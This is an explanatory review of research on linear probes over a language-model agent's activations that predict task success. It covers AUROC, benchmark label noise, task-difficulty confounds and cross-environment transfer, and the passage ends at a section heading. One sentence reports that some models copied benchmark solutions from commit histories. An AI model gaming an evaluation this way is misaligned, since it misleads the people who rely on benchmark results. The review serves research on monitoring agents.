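# Do probes that predict a language-model agent's success transfer between environments?

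## What a success probe is and why its transfer matters

A success probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and predicts whether the model will complete its task, or has already completed it. Researchers train the probe on records of a model working in one setting, such as repairing software. The simplest check is to test it on new tasks from the same setting. In a transfer test, which is more demanding, researchers apply the same trained probe to another setting, such as shopping on a website, and check whether its predictions are still accurate.

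### Agents, environments and runs

A language model repeatedly produces the next token (a short piece of text) from the tokens so far. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that carries out the actions the model writes, such as commands or clicks. The software adds the result of each action to the text, and the model continues from there. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the conventional use of a language model, in which the model generates one response from a fixed input.

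The environment, on the other side of that loop, consists of the tasks, the tools, the observations returned to the agent, and the rule for scoring success. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses two environments, TextCraft and WebShop. In TextCraft, the agent has to craft a target item by following recipes with several steps. In WebShop, it searches a store, clicks on products and options, and buys something that should match a customer's request. Coding environments give the agent a real code repository with a problem to fix, and a test suite checks whether the fix works. In mathematics, the scoring rule may just compare the agent's answer with a reference answer. "Success" is therefore a different event in each environment, even when all of them record it as a 1 or 0.

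A trajectory, or run, is the full record of an agent's one attempt at a task. Ruan and colleagues write it as a sequence of rounds, (s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …), where s is what the agent observes and a is the action it takes, with a binary outcome y at the end. Runs can be long; in the coding data collected for *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), the median run has 52 steps and about 36,000 tokens.

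### The residual stream and the linear probe

Current language models are mostly transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, that begins as an encoding of the token itself. Every layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum the residual stream. After layer ℓ it is

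h = e + o₁ + o₂ + … + o_ℓ

where e is the token's initial encoding and each o is what one layer added. The stream does no processing of its own; it is the channel through which all layers communicate. Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, moves information from one token position to another, which is why the vector at the last token of a long run can carry information about what happened many steps earlier. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Both models in the study by Silva and colleagues have 2,048.

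A run therefore produces one vector for each layer at each token, and the researcher has to choose which to use. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) uses the vector at the last token of the trajectory so far. Ruan and colleagues use the vector at the last token of the action the agent writes in each round, from a single layer they fix in advance.

A linear probe turns the chosen vector into a probability:

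p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the residual-stream vector. Fitting the probe to labelled runs sets the weights w, one for each entry of h, and the bias b, a single number that shifts every score by the same amount. The product w·h multiplies w and h entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts any number z into one between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the predicted probability of success. For example, a toy model whose stream has three entries might have h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.5, −1) and b = −0.2. Then w·h = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6, adding the bias gives 0.4, and p is about 0.60.

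The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, called the success direction. The score rises as h moves along this direction and stays the same as h moves at right angles to it. A researcher can apply one w to the same model when it is editing code and when it is buying shoes, because the model uses the same coordinates for both. Applying that w to a different model would make no sense, because a given entry in the stream has no fixed meaning from model to model. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour.

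The technique goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), in which Alain and Bengio fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks. Their formula handles any number of classes and reduces to the one above when there are two. They compared probes to thermometers at many points in a system, since each probe takes a measurement without influencing the model. They describe inserting probes as a way to test whether a given part of the model contains information about some factor.

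The probe is kept simple because a large network might work out the answer from information in h, and its accuracy would then partly reflect its own computation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses linear probes for this reason, since they are simple enough to read what a state encodes without learning the task. However, a linear probe can miss information that is encoded nonlinearly.

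### Scoring a probe with AUROC

The usual score for a probe is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed that this area equals the probability that a reader of medical scans ranks a randomly chosen diseased patient as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a success probe, it is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counted as half. AUROC can be computed by pairing every success with every failure, giving each pair 1 if the success has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise, and taking the average.

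Five runs are enough to show it.

| Run | Outcome | Probe score p |
|---|---|---|
| A | success | 0.90 |
| B | success | 0.60 |
| C | failure | 0.70 |
| D | failure | 0.60 |
| E | failure | 0.20 |

Two successes and three failures make six pairs. Run A ranks above all three failures, which gives 3 points. Run B ranks below C, ties with D and ranks above E, which gives 1.5 points. The AUROC is 4.5/6 = 0.75. A perfect ranking would give 1, and a random one would average 0.5. In a transfer test, a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank the new environment's failures above its successes.

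AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which makes it convenient for comparing environments with different success rates. Where four runs in five fail, a classifier that predicts failure every time is right 80% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. However, a probe can keep ranking runs equally well in a new environment while a fixed threshold on its scores stops working. Suppose that w·h drops by 3 for every run in the table. The scores become roughly 0.31, 0.07, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.01. Their order is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.75, but a monitor that stops any run scoring below 0.5 would now stop all five, including the two that were going to succeed.

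### Three predictions that go by the name of success

The same formula can give the probability of different events, depending on the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States* uses it with a label that records whether copying a hidden state from a run with written-out reasoning into a run without such reasoning recovers the right answer. The paper distinguishes this from whether the model's own answer is correct. *Claim Laundering* (2026) probes for whether an agent's last step took effect. Even among probes that target success at the task, the literature uses "success" for three different predictions.

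One kind of success probe forecasts the outcome before the model acts, when it has processed the task but written nothing. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) fits linear probes to the residual stream at this point, with either a binary label (whether the answer was correct) or a success rate as the target. If an agent attempts the same task ten times from the same prompt, the activations at this point are identical each time, and so is the probe's score. The score may therefore separate tasks the model tends to solve from tasks it tends to fail, but it cannot predict which of the ten attempts will succeed.

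A mid-run forecast also predicts the final outcome, but from activations partway through the run. Ruan and colleagues fit a separate probe for each of the first six rounds, using only the runs still in progress at that round. By then the activations may reflect what has happened in this attempt, such as an error message or a search that returned the wrong products. They still reflect the task too, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues warn that a predictor can look strong across many tasks just by recognising which ones are hard.

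The remaining prediction, a correctness reading, is whether the current answer or program meets the standard. Silva and colleagues label each version of the code by whether it passes the benchmark's tests. Every token the agent generates gets the label of the most recent edit. The original code counts as edit zero, so tokens generated before the first edit also have a label. Silva and colleagues also train probes to predict whether the program will pass k steps later, with a separate probe for each k, up to 50. These look-ahead probes fall somewhere between a correctness reading and a mid-run forecast.

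These predictions can have different correct labels for the same vector. Suppose an agent is fixing a date-parsing bug. At step 10 it has read some files and changed nothing, so the program still fails its tests, but the run will end in a working fix. The correct label is therefore 0 for a correctness reading and 1 for a mid-run forecast. In another run, the code passes at step 30, but at step 35 the agent tidies up a function, breaks it and never repairs it. At step 30 of that run, the label is 1 for the correctness reading and 0 for the forecast. A probe that has learned one of these targets won't necessarily predict the other well, even with the same model, environment and tasks.

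A comparison between environments is most informative when the probe makes the same kind of prediction in both. Suppose a probe that forecasts, before a model answers a mathematics question, whether the answer will be correct does badly at judging the correctness of half-written programs. Both the environment and the kind of prediction have changed, so we can't tell from the failure which change caused it.

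### The question

A success probe fitted on coding runs transfers to web shopping if, with its weights unchanged, it still ranks successful shopping runs above failed ones.

If a probe fitted on coding runs also predicts success on shopping runs, the model may have one signal that a run is going well, active in both environments. If it doesn't, the model may have several local signals, such as one tied to passing tests and another to finding the right product. Suppose the stream has only two entries. In the shared case, successful runs have a higher first entry than failed ones in both environments, so the coding probe, which puts its weight on the first entry, also works for shopping. In the local case, success raises the first entry in coding and the second in shopping. The coding probe then scores about 0.5 on shopping runs, although a probe fitted on those runs would do well. Real activations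 can combine a shared component with local ones, so transfer may well be a matter of degree.

Success probes are of interest partly because failed runs use time and computation before anyone knows they have failed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues list three actions a good predictor could trigger: ending the run, asking a human for help, or changing the agent's strategy. Ruan and colleagues implement the first with a series of gates that abort a run when its predicted risk of failure passes a threshold. But training a probe requires labelled runs, and Ruan and colleagues collected 800 for each pair of model and environment. A probe that transferred would reduce that work in each new setting. Transfer would matter even more where no labels exist, since a user's open-ended request usually comes without a test suite.

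Transfer also matters because it can help show what training does to agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives a reward from the environment's scoring rule, and is updated to make rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers can train a single set of weights this way across many environments. The procedure does not directly require an internal estimate of success, but one could arise as a by-product. Silva and colleagues make a similar but narrower suggestion about code. They expect feedback from compilers and test suites, particularly during reinforcement learning, to push models towards richer internal representations of programs. Training across many environments might favour one general representation of doing well, since the reward is the same kind of number everywhere. It might instead favour a separate representation for each environment, because the evidence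 of success varies from a passing test to a matching product page. Transfer tests are one of the few direct ways to gather evidence on which of these a trained agent has.

They would not show that the agent wants to succeed, because a probe may pick up a forecast that plays no part in choosing the next action. *Claim Laundering* gives a similar caution about its own probes, noting that recovering some information with a linear readout does not show how the model uses it.

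## Training a probe within one environment

Before testing a success probe in a second environment, a researcher has to train one that works in the first. This means collecting runs, labelling them, picking an activation vector from each, fitting a logistic regression and scoring it on tasks not used in the fitting. A mistake in any of these steps can make the probe look better or worse than it is, which makes a drop in its score in the second environment hard to interpret.

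### Collecting and labelling runs

The data come from one agent's runs on many tasks, usually with several runs per task. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so an agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeated runs let the researcher compare a success and a failure on the same task, where task difficulty can't explain the difference. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which learns a representation of agent runs for predicting their outcome, notes that people would consult a predictor only on these tasks with mixed outcomes. Some reinforcement-learning methods already run the agent several times on each task and score every attempt, so they produce suitable data as a by-product.

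If an agent solves a task with probability q, the chance that r runs include both outcomes is, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues set out,

1 − q^r − (1 − q)^r

If an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time, the chance of seeing both a success and a failure is 34% with four runs and 57% with eight. Many tasks have success rates even closer to 0 or 1. In the coding data from Silva and colleagues, with ten attempts at each of 500 tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found mixed outcomes on only 40.6% of tasks for one model and 34.8% for the other. But extra repeats leave fewer runs for new tasks, and a probe trained on few tasks is unlikely to learn anything general. For each pairing of model and environment, Ruan and colleagues use 800 runs, with eight on each of 100 tasks in TextCraft and four on each of 200 tasks in WebShop.

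The labels come from the environment's scoring rule. In the simplest scheme, every vector from a run is labeled with the run's final outcome, even a vector from the first round. Ruan and colleagues predict failure instead of success. This doesn't change AUROC, because reversing both the labels and the scores doesn't change which pairs are ranked correctly.

### Choosing the token and the layer

Attention carries information only forwards through the text, so only the last token of a prefix can draw on all of it. Ruan and colleagues use the last token of each action. They save the text of the run and later feed it through the model again to get the activations at that token. The same text and weights give essentially the same activations, so a researcher with access to the weights can train probes on old logs.

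No theory predicts which layer will work best, so researchers try several. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* trains a probe at every layer for each of the few tokens that follow the instruction. Keeping the best of many probes is itself a form of fitting and can inflate the measured score. If 60 probes all have a true AUROC of 0.70, the highest measured value might be 0.75 by luck.

To avoid this, the researcher has to choose the layer without looking at the test tasks. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) does this with nested cross-validation. The study uses 444 programming problems, and its probe predicts from the prompt alone whether Qwen3-4B's first program will pass the tests. Di Cicco sets aside a fifth of the problems for testing and uses five-fold cross-validation on the rest to compare layers and penalty strengths. Di Cicco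 then refits the probe on all the remaining problems, using the best combination, and tests it once on the problems set aside. Over 50 repetitions with different random splits, the average AUROC was 0.881. The choice of layer mattered little here, since all eight candidate layers scored between 0.873 and 0.878 in cross-validation. It could matter much more with a longer list of layers and positions, or with fewer tasks.

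Ruan and colleagues chose a different layer for each model: 28 for Qwen3-1.7B, 20 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 14 for Llama-3.2-3B. They describe a separate pilot set only for Qwen-2.5-7B, so they may have chosen the other two models' layers using the test data, which could make those AUROCs slightly too high.

### Fitting the probe and splitting the tasks

Entries of the residual stream differ widely in scale. The usual first step is to standardise them, subtracting each entry's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, with both computed on the training runs only. Logistic regression then finds the weights w and bias b that minimise

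½‖w‖² + C · Σ loss

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and Σ adds up the loss over all training runs. A success to which the probe gives probability p has a loss of −log p, and a failure has −log(1 − p). Giving a successful run p = 0.9 therefore costs about 0.11, and giving it p = 0.1 costs about 2.3. The term ½‖w‖² is a penalty on large weights, and a smaller C makes it count for more.

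The probe needs this penalty because it has so many weights. Each of Di Cicco's vectors has 2,560 entries, and each training set has about 355 problems. With more entries than examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate the successes from the failures perfectly, even if the labels are random. The penalty limits how much the probe can rely on the small accidental differences that make such a separation possible. Ruan and colleagues use C = 1 throughout. Di Cicco tries five values from 0.001 to 10, and the best combination is most often layer 30 with C = 0.001, the strongest penalty of the five.

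The split between training and test data has to keep all runs of a task together. Suppose the agent fails all eight runs of a TextCraft task because it never manages to craft the requested item. A random split might put six of those runs in the training set and two in the test set. Because the activations reflect which item the agent is trying to make, the probe can learn to associate that item with failure and get both test runs right without learning anything about how runs go wrong. Ruan and colleagues rotate the tasks through several folds, so that each run gets its score from a probe trained only on other tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* splits by question because states from the same chain of reasoning are strongly correlated.

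A quick check for leaks between the training and test sets is to swap outcomes between whole tasks, keeping each task's runs together, and refit the probe. AUROC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays clearly higher, some test tasks are probably also in the training set. Even without leaks, a split by task draws both sets from the same environment, so a transfer test has to hold out an entire environment.

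### Crafting, shopping and household runs

Ruan and colleagues trained per-round probes on six pairings of model and environment. On TextCraft, AUROC is already 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B at round 1, when the agent has written only one action. On WebShop, the probe for Qwen3-1.7B starts at 0.591, reaches 0.896 by round 3 and later exceeds 0.92, while the probe for Llama-3.2-3B stays near chance until after round 2. The probes may do better early on TextCraft because much of what makes a crafting task hard is visible from the start, whereas a shopping run depends on what the search returns.

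Over a third of all runs finish within the first two rounds, so the figures for later rounds cover fewer runs. AUROC can therefore rise because there is better evidence about each run, or because runs that were hard to classify have finished. WebShop runs last longer, so this matters less there, and the rise from 0.591 to 0.896 probably comes mostly from better evidence.

Ruan and colleagues also try ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as cleaning a mug and putting it in a cabinet. On 477 runs over 120 tasks, the probe reaches 0.815 for Qwen-2.5-7B. It reaches 0.764 for Qwen3-1.7B, which succeeds in only 106 of its runs.

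Ruan and colleagues fitted new probe weights on WebShop runs and did the same for ALFWorld, so only the method carried over between environments. This includes WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, which the paper calls its "strongest transfer case". They say that zero-shot transfer "remains untested", and they expect that a change of environment would require new labelled data for both the probe and its thresholds. Two probes with an AUROC of 0.85 in their own environments might use nearly the same direction or unrelated ones. One could check this without running the agent again by applying the TextCraft weights to the stored WebShop vectors, since each model's probes read the same layer in both environments.

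Does the probe need the activations at all? Ruan and colleagues compare it with a logistic regression on five features of the agent's behaviour:

- the average log-probability of the tokens in the current action
- the same average over earlier rounds
- the number of generated tokens
- the length of the prefix
- the number of earlier rounds in which the environment's reply contained a word such as "error" or "invalid"

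This behavioural score is barely better than chance at round 1 and becomes useful around rounds 3 and 4. They compare the two scores by running their early-stopping gates on each, with thresholds meant to let 95% of eventually successful runs finish. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the probe saves 41.6% of generated tokens and the behavioural score saves 9.9%. For Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, the figures are 42.2% and 24.8%. Adding the behavioural features to the probe brings no further gain.

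So the activations contain information about the outcome that these five features miss. The features are a fairly weak baseline, as Ruan and colleagues partly acknowledge when they say they deliberately chose ones that take little compute. None of the features identifies the item the agent has to craft or the product it has to find, while the activations can reflect both. Much of the probe's early advantage could come from recognising hard tasks, and a pooled AUROC can't rule this out. A classifier given the task description would be a fairer baseline at round 1.

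Di Cicco runs such a check on prompt length, which alone predicts with an AUROC of 0.657 whether the program will pass. Di Cicco then uses linear regression to remove the part of each activation entry that prompt length can predict, and refits the probe. Its AUROC drops from 0.881 to 0.842. Prompt length therefore accounts for only a small part of the signal, although other properties of the problem could account for more.

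### Labels for single steps

Labeling every step with the outcome of the whole run is crude. If an agent searches the right shelves for five steps and then ruins the run by opening a drawer that doesn't exist, the first five steps still count as failures. *From Actions to Understanding* tries to label each step separately, using Llama-2-7B agents in ALFWorld and in ScienceWorld, a text environment with elementary science experiments.

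The method first estimates how promising the situation is after each step. The agent plays the run to its end several times from that point, with fresh random choices each time, and the average final reward becomes the step's reward. If seven of ten continuations earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the step's reward is 0.7. This reward is still a forecast of the outcome, but it averages over several continuations, whereas an ordinary outcome label records the result of only one.

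The rewards then have to become labels of success or failure, and this is where conformal prediction comes in. Conformal prediction compares a new case with a calibration set, a collection of cases already known to belong to some group, and measures how unusual the new case would be as a member. With n calibration cases, the result is a p-value:

p = (number of calibration cases at least as unusual as the new one + 1) / (n + 1)

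If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration cases, the chance that its p-value falls below a threshold ε is at most ε, whatever the shape of the distribution.

*From Actions to Understanding* compares each step with successful steps and with failing steps. A low reward is unusual for a successful step, and a high reward is unusual for a failing one. With ε = 0.1, a step gets the label "success" if its p-value is at least 0.1 among the successful steps and below 0.1 among the failing ones. It gets the label "failure" if the reverse is true.

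Suppose there are 19 successful and 19 failing calibration steps, and a new step has a reward of 0.7. Six of the successful steps have a reward of 0.7 or lower, so the p-value for success is 7/20 = 0.35. None of the failing steps has a reward that high, so the p-value for failure is 1/20 = 0.05, and the new step counts as a success. A second new step has a reward of 0.4. Two successful steps are at or below that level and four failing steps are at or above it, so the p-values are 0.15 for success and 0.25 for failure. This step would not be unusual in either group, so it gets no label.

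The procedure limits the chance of classifying a successful step as a failure, or a failing step as a success, to 10%. That guarantee assumes the calibration steps are labeled correctly. Leaving out the ambiguous steps also makes the task easier than it would be in use, where a monitor has to score every step.

The probes are again linear, with a separate one for each layer and each step number. The paper reports accuracy (the share of correct predictions) instead of AUROC, for four layers and for steps 2 to 10:

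| Test set | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, familiar kinds of task | 83% | 100% |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar tasks | 50% | 100% |
| ALFWorld | 60% | 95% |

These high accuracies probably rest on very few cases. At step 7, the accuracies on familiar ScienceWorld tasks are 83% and 92%, which is what 10 and 11 correct predictions out of 12 would give. Every ALFWorld figure is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 test steps. The paper also reports both 100% accuracy and an F1 score (a measure that combines missed successes and falsely predicted ones) of 0.67 for the same probe. These can't both be right, and the most likely explanation is that the captions of two tables were swapped. Also, the ScienceWorld agent completes most of its tasks, so a probe that always predicted success might have high accuracy.

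Accuracy peaks at step 2 in both environments. In ScienceWorld this is the agent's first real action, because at step 1 it only acknowledges its instructions. The agent has had little time to make mistakes by then, which suggests that the probe is detecting something about the task. The paper attributes ALFWorld's lower accuracies to its single reward at the end of a run. ScienceWorld gives partial credit for sub-goals, so its step rewards are more precise.

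The paper also describes its directions of success and failure as separable across domains, but the researchers did not test any probe from one environment in the other. "Out-of-distribution" here refers to ScienceWorld tasks that the agent had not seen in training, and they trained separate probes for ALFWorld on ALFWorld runs. A test across environments would have been hard to interpret because they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B separately for each one, so both the tasks and the model's weights would have changed.

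### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Both ways of labelling depend on the environment's scoring rule, and in coding that rule is often wrong. One example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems drawn from real software projects, with tests that the agent never sees. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description of about 82 of the 138 (59.4%). That is 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any flawed problems outside the audit.

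Some of the tests require details that are missing from the problem description. In one problem, from the code checker pylint, the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description doesn't include that name, so a correct solution that calls the function something else fails. Other tests require additional work, as in a problem from the mathematics library sympy where the description covers one bug but the tests cover three.

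OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too, with no better results. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that, of the 731 public tasks, a review by AI agents with a final human check found 200 broken (27.4%), and a review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about a separate audit of the full set, gives a lower estimate of 15 to 24% of tasks that are unsolvable.

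Runs can also be wrongly labeled "success". The engineers in OpenAI's review judged that 9.4% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks had tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Such runs are labeled "success" even though the agent didn't work out the solution itself.

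Wrong labels in the test set pull AUROC towards 0.5. Let α be the share of recorded successes that are really failures, and β the share of recorded failures that are really successes. AUROC compares a recorded success with a recorded failure. In a fraction (1 − α)(1 − β) of these pairs both labels are right, and the probe ranks the pair correctly with probability A, its true AUROC. In a fraction αβ both labels are wrong, and the chance is 1 − A. The remaining pairs consist of two runs of the same true kind, which the probe can only order by chance. Adding up the three cases gives a formula that Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove:

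measured AUROC = (1 − α − β) · A + (α + β)/2

Noise therefore multiplies the distance between the probe's AUROC and 0.5 by 1 − α − β. For example, if half of 1,000 coding runs are truly correct, and the tests reject 20% of the correct programs and accept 5% of the wrong ones, there will be 425 recorded successes, 25 of them false, and 575 recorded failures, 100 of them false. That gives α = 0.06 and β = 0.17. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.90 would then have a measured AUROC of about 0.81, and even a perfect probe would get no higher than 0.88.

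This can distort a transfer test. If a probe is equally good at coding and shopping, but only the coding tests have this much noise, it will score 0.90 on shopping and 0.81 on coding. Someone could easily mistake the gap for a failure to transfer. Noise in the training labels does less systematic harm. Menon and colleagues show that the scoring function with the best AUROC on noisy labels also has the best AUROC on clean ones, so the main effect is that training needs more data.

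The formula assumes that labelling errors are random among the truly correct runs and among the truly incorrect ones, but broken benchmark tasks cause systematic errors. If a test requires a function name that no agent would guess, every run of that task fails. A probe can learn to recognise such tasks and correctly predict failure, so its measured AUROC may be higher than its AUROC for real correctness. Recognising these tasks would not help the probe in a new environment with sound tests.

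Keeping only tasks with mixed outcomes removes those that no run can pass, but it doesn't remove tasks like the pylint one, where some runs may guess the right name by chance. The probe would then have to predict which runs guessed correctly. Dropping tasks that an audit has flagged is safer. For environments without an audit, reading a sample of failed runs by hand gives at least a rough estimate of β, and reading a sample of successful runs gives a rough estimate of α.

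## Telling task difficulty apart from the course of a run

Even with perfect labels, a success probe can reach a high AUROC just by detecting which tasks are hard. If it gives all runs of hard tasks low scores, most failures rank below most successes. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues examined how much this matters for agents, and Bulut (2026) did the same for mathematical reasoning in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*.

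### Two Django tasks

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks from Django, a web framework written in Python. The same agent tried each task ten times. It solved django-10914 nine times and django-10973 only once. Suppose a predictor never looks at the runs and simply gives every run of the first task a score of 0.9 and every run of the second a score of 0.1. There are 10 successes and 10 failures, which make 100 pairs:

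| Success from | Failure from | Pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | django-10914 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| django-10973 | django-10973 | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (all ties) |
| django-10914 | django-10973 | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| django-10973 | django-10914 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |

The total is 90 points out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. The within-task AUROC uses only the 18 pairs in the first two rows and is exactly 0.50. The predictor is good for identifying which task is harder, but it is useless for deciding whether to stop the agent's seventh attempt at django-10973.

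Ordinary training pushes a probe towards this solution. If the probe assigns all 20 runs a probability of 0.5, its average loss is 0.69. Assigning 0.9 to one task's runs and 0.1 to the other's cuts the loss by more than half, to 0.33, without using any difference between runs of the same task.

### Splitting the pooled score

Each pair of a success and a failure comes either from one task or from two different tasks. Let w be the share of pairs that come from one task. AUROC is an average over pairs, so it splits into two parts:

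pooled = w × within + (1 − w) × cross

Here "cross" is the AUROC over pairs from different tasks. In the Django example, w = 18/100 and the within-task AUROC is 0.5. The predictor gets 81 of the 82 cross-task pairs right, so the cross-task AUROC is 81/82. The formula gives 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 81/82 = 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90, as before.

If the agent has S successes and F failures on a task, that task supplies S × F same-task pairs, and

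w = Σ(S × F) / (ΣS × ΣF)

where each Σ runs over all tasks. The within-task AUROC is the average of the tasks' own AUROCs, weighted by S × F. A task with five successes and five failures therefore counts almost three times as much as one with nine and one, and a task with only one kind of outcome doesn't count at all. When a dataset has several models, "same task" here means the same model on the same task.

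The Django example has an unusually large w because it has only two tasks. With m tasks and equally many runs of each, w can be at most 1/m. Ruan and colleagues used 100 TextCraft tasks, so at least 99% of the pairs used to compute the round-1 AUROC compare runs of different tasks. If a probe went from chance to a perfect ranking within every task while the order of the cross-task pairs stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by at most 0.005.

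With one run per task, w is zero and the within-task AUROC is undefined. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict failure from an agent's last three actions and their results. The predictor's AUROC is about 0.64 at the fifth step of coding runs by GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent attempted each task only once, so nobody can tell from these data how much of the 0.64 reflects task difficulty.

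A high cross-task AUROC could mean that a probe detects only task difficulty or that it tracks the course of each run, since either would help it rank pairs of runs from different tasks. The pooled score is consistent with both explanations, but a within-task score can distinguish them because it compares runs of the same task.

### What the score measures for coding agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues collected datasets in which the same model had attempted the same tasks repeatedly. The last two rows show the coding runs that Silva and colleagues had published.

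| Dataset | Model | Runs | Tasks | Model–task pairs with mixed outcomes | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 926 | 0.00025 |
| SWE-rebench (coding) | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1,741 | 0.000034 |
| LiveClawBench (assistant tasks in ten domains) | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 500 | 0.000088 |
| SWE-bench (coding) | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 203 | 0.00068 |
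| SWE-bench (coding) | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 174 | not given |

The main control is a "difficulty oracle", which scores a run by how often the same model failed the same task. On the SWE-agent runs, it reaches a pooled AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500. On SWE-rebench, its pooled AUROC is 0.974. Published failure predictors for agents typically have reported AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94, so a predictor that ignores the current run can match or beat them.

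When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compute the oracle's pooled score, they leave out the run being scored, because otherwise its own outcome would help predict it. But Bulut points out that this makes the score misleading within a task. For example, the agent failed one of its ten runs of django-10914. The failed run scores 9/9 because the other nine all succeeded, while each successful run scores only 8/9. Every failure therefore ranks above every success, and the arithmetic alone makes the within-task AUROC 0. Within a task, the right reference is the plain average over all runs, which gives every run the same score and an AUROC of 0.5.

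The oracle also uses a record of earlier attempts at each task, which no probe has for a new task. Difficulty is harder to predict without that record. A classifier given only the problem description and repository name reaches pooled AUROCs of 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. On LiveClawBench, where the benchmark's creators assigned each task a difficulty tier, the tier and domain together give an AUROC of 0.826. The oracle therefore shows how high an AUROC task difficulty alone could produce. Determining whether an actual predictor detects difficulty or the course of a run requires comparing its pooled and within-task scores.

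Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues did this first with predictors that read the agent's visible behaviour, such as message lengths, errors, repeated actions and the text itself. On the SWE-agent runs, the gap is large at every point:

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 |

On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stays between 0.49 and 0.51 during the first twenty turns, while the pooled AUROC is about 0.66 to 0.67. This is the study's best-supported negative result because it draws on 1,741 tasks with mixed outcomes. EarlyEval, a published monitor, shows the same pattern on these runs. Before the agent acts, EarlyEval's pooled AUROC is already as high as 0.72, while its within-task AUROC is necessarily 0.500. Even at the end of the run, the within-task AUROC is below 0.58.

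### Probes on hidden states

The model might represent information internally that its visible behaviour doesn't show. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed the SWE-bench runs of the two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They cut each run after the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns and recorded activations from layers 10, 20, 30 and 40 at the last token the agent had written. They fitted linear probes to these activations, splitting the data by task. To save memory, they excluded Laguna runs above 16,000 tokens, which left 142 tasks with mixed outcomes.

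The average within-task AUROC is 0.513 for Laguna and 0.509 for Qwen. After correction for multiple tests, no combination of layer and turn differs significantly from chance for Laguna, and only one does for Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.551. The method seems sound, because the probe scored 1.000 when the researchers planted a feature that encoded the outcome, and close to chance when they used random noise or shuffled labels.

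A weak signal could still have escaped. The standard error for Laguna is 0.0193, and the smallest effect that the study had an 80% chance of detecting is

0.5 + 2.80 × 0.0193 ≈ 0.554

The factor 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for an 80% chance of detection. The test would very probably have detected a true within-task AUROC of 0.60, but it might have missed one of 0.53. The result comes from linear probes trained on all runs together, and a probe trained to compare runs of the same task might do somewhat better. The researchers tried this with behavioural features on the SWE-agent runs, where it reached only 0.526 after one turn and 0.547 after five.

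### Length, repository and where to cut the run

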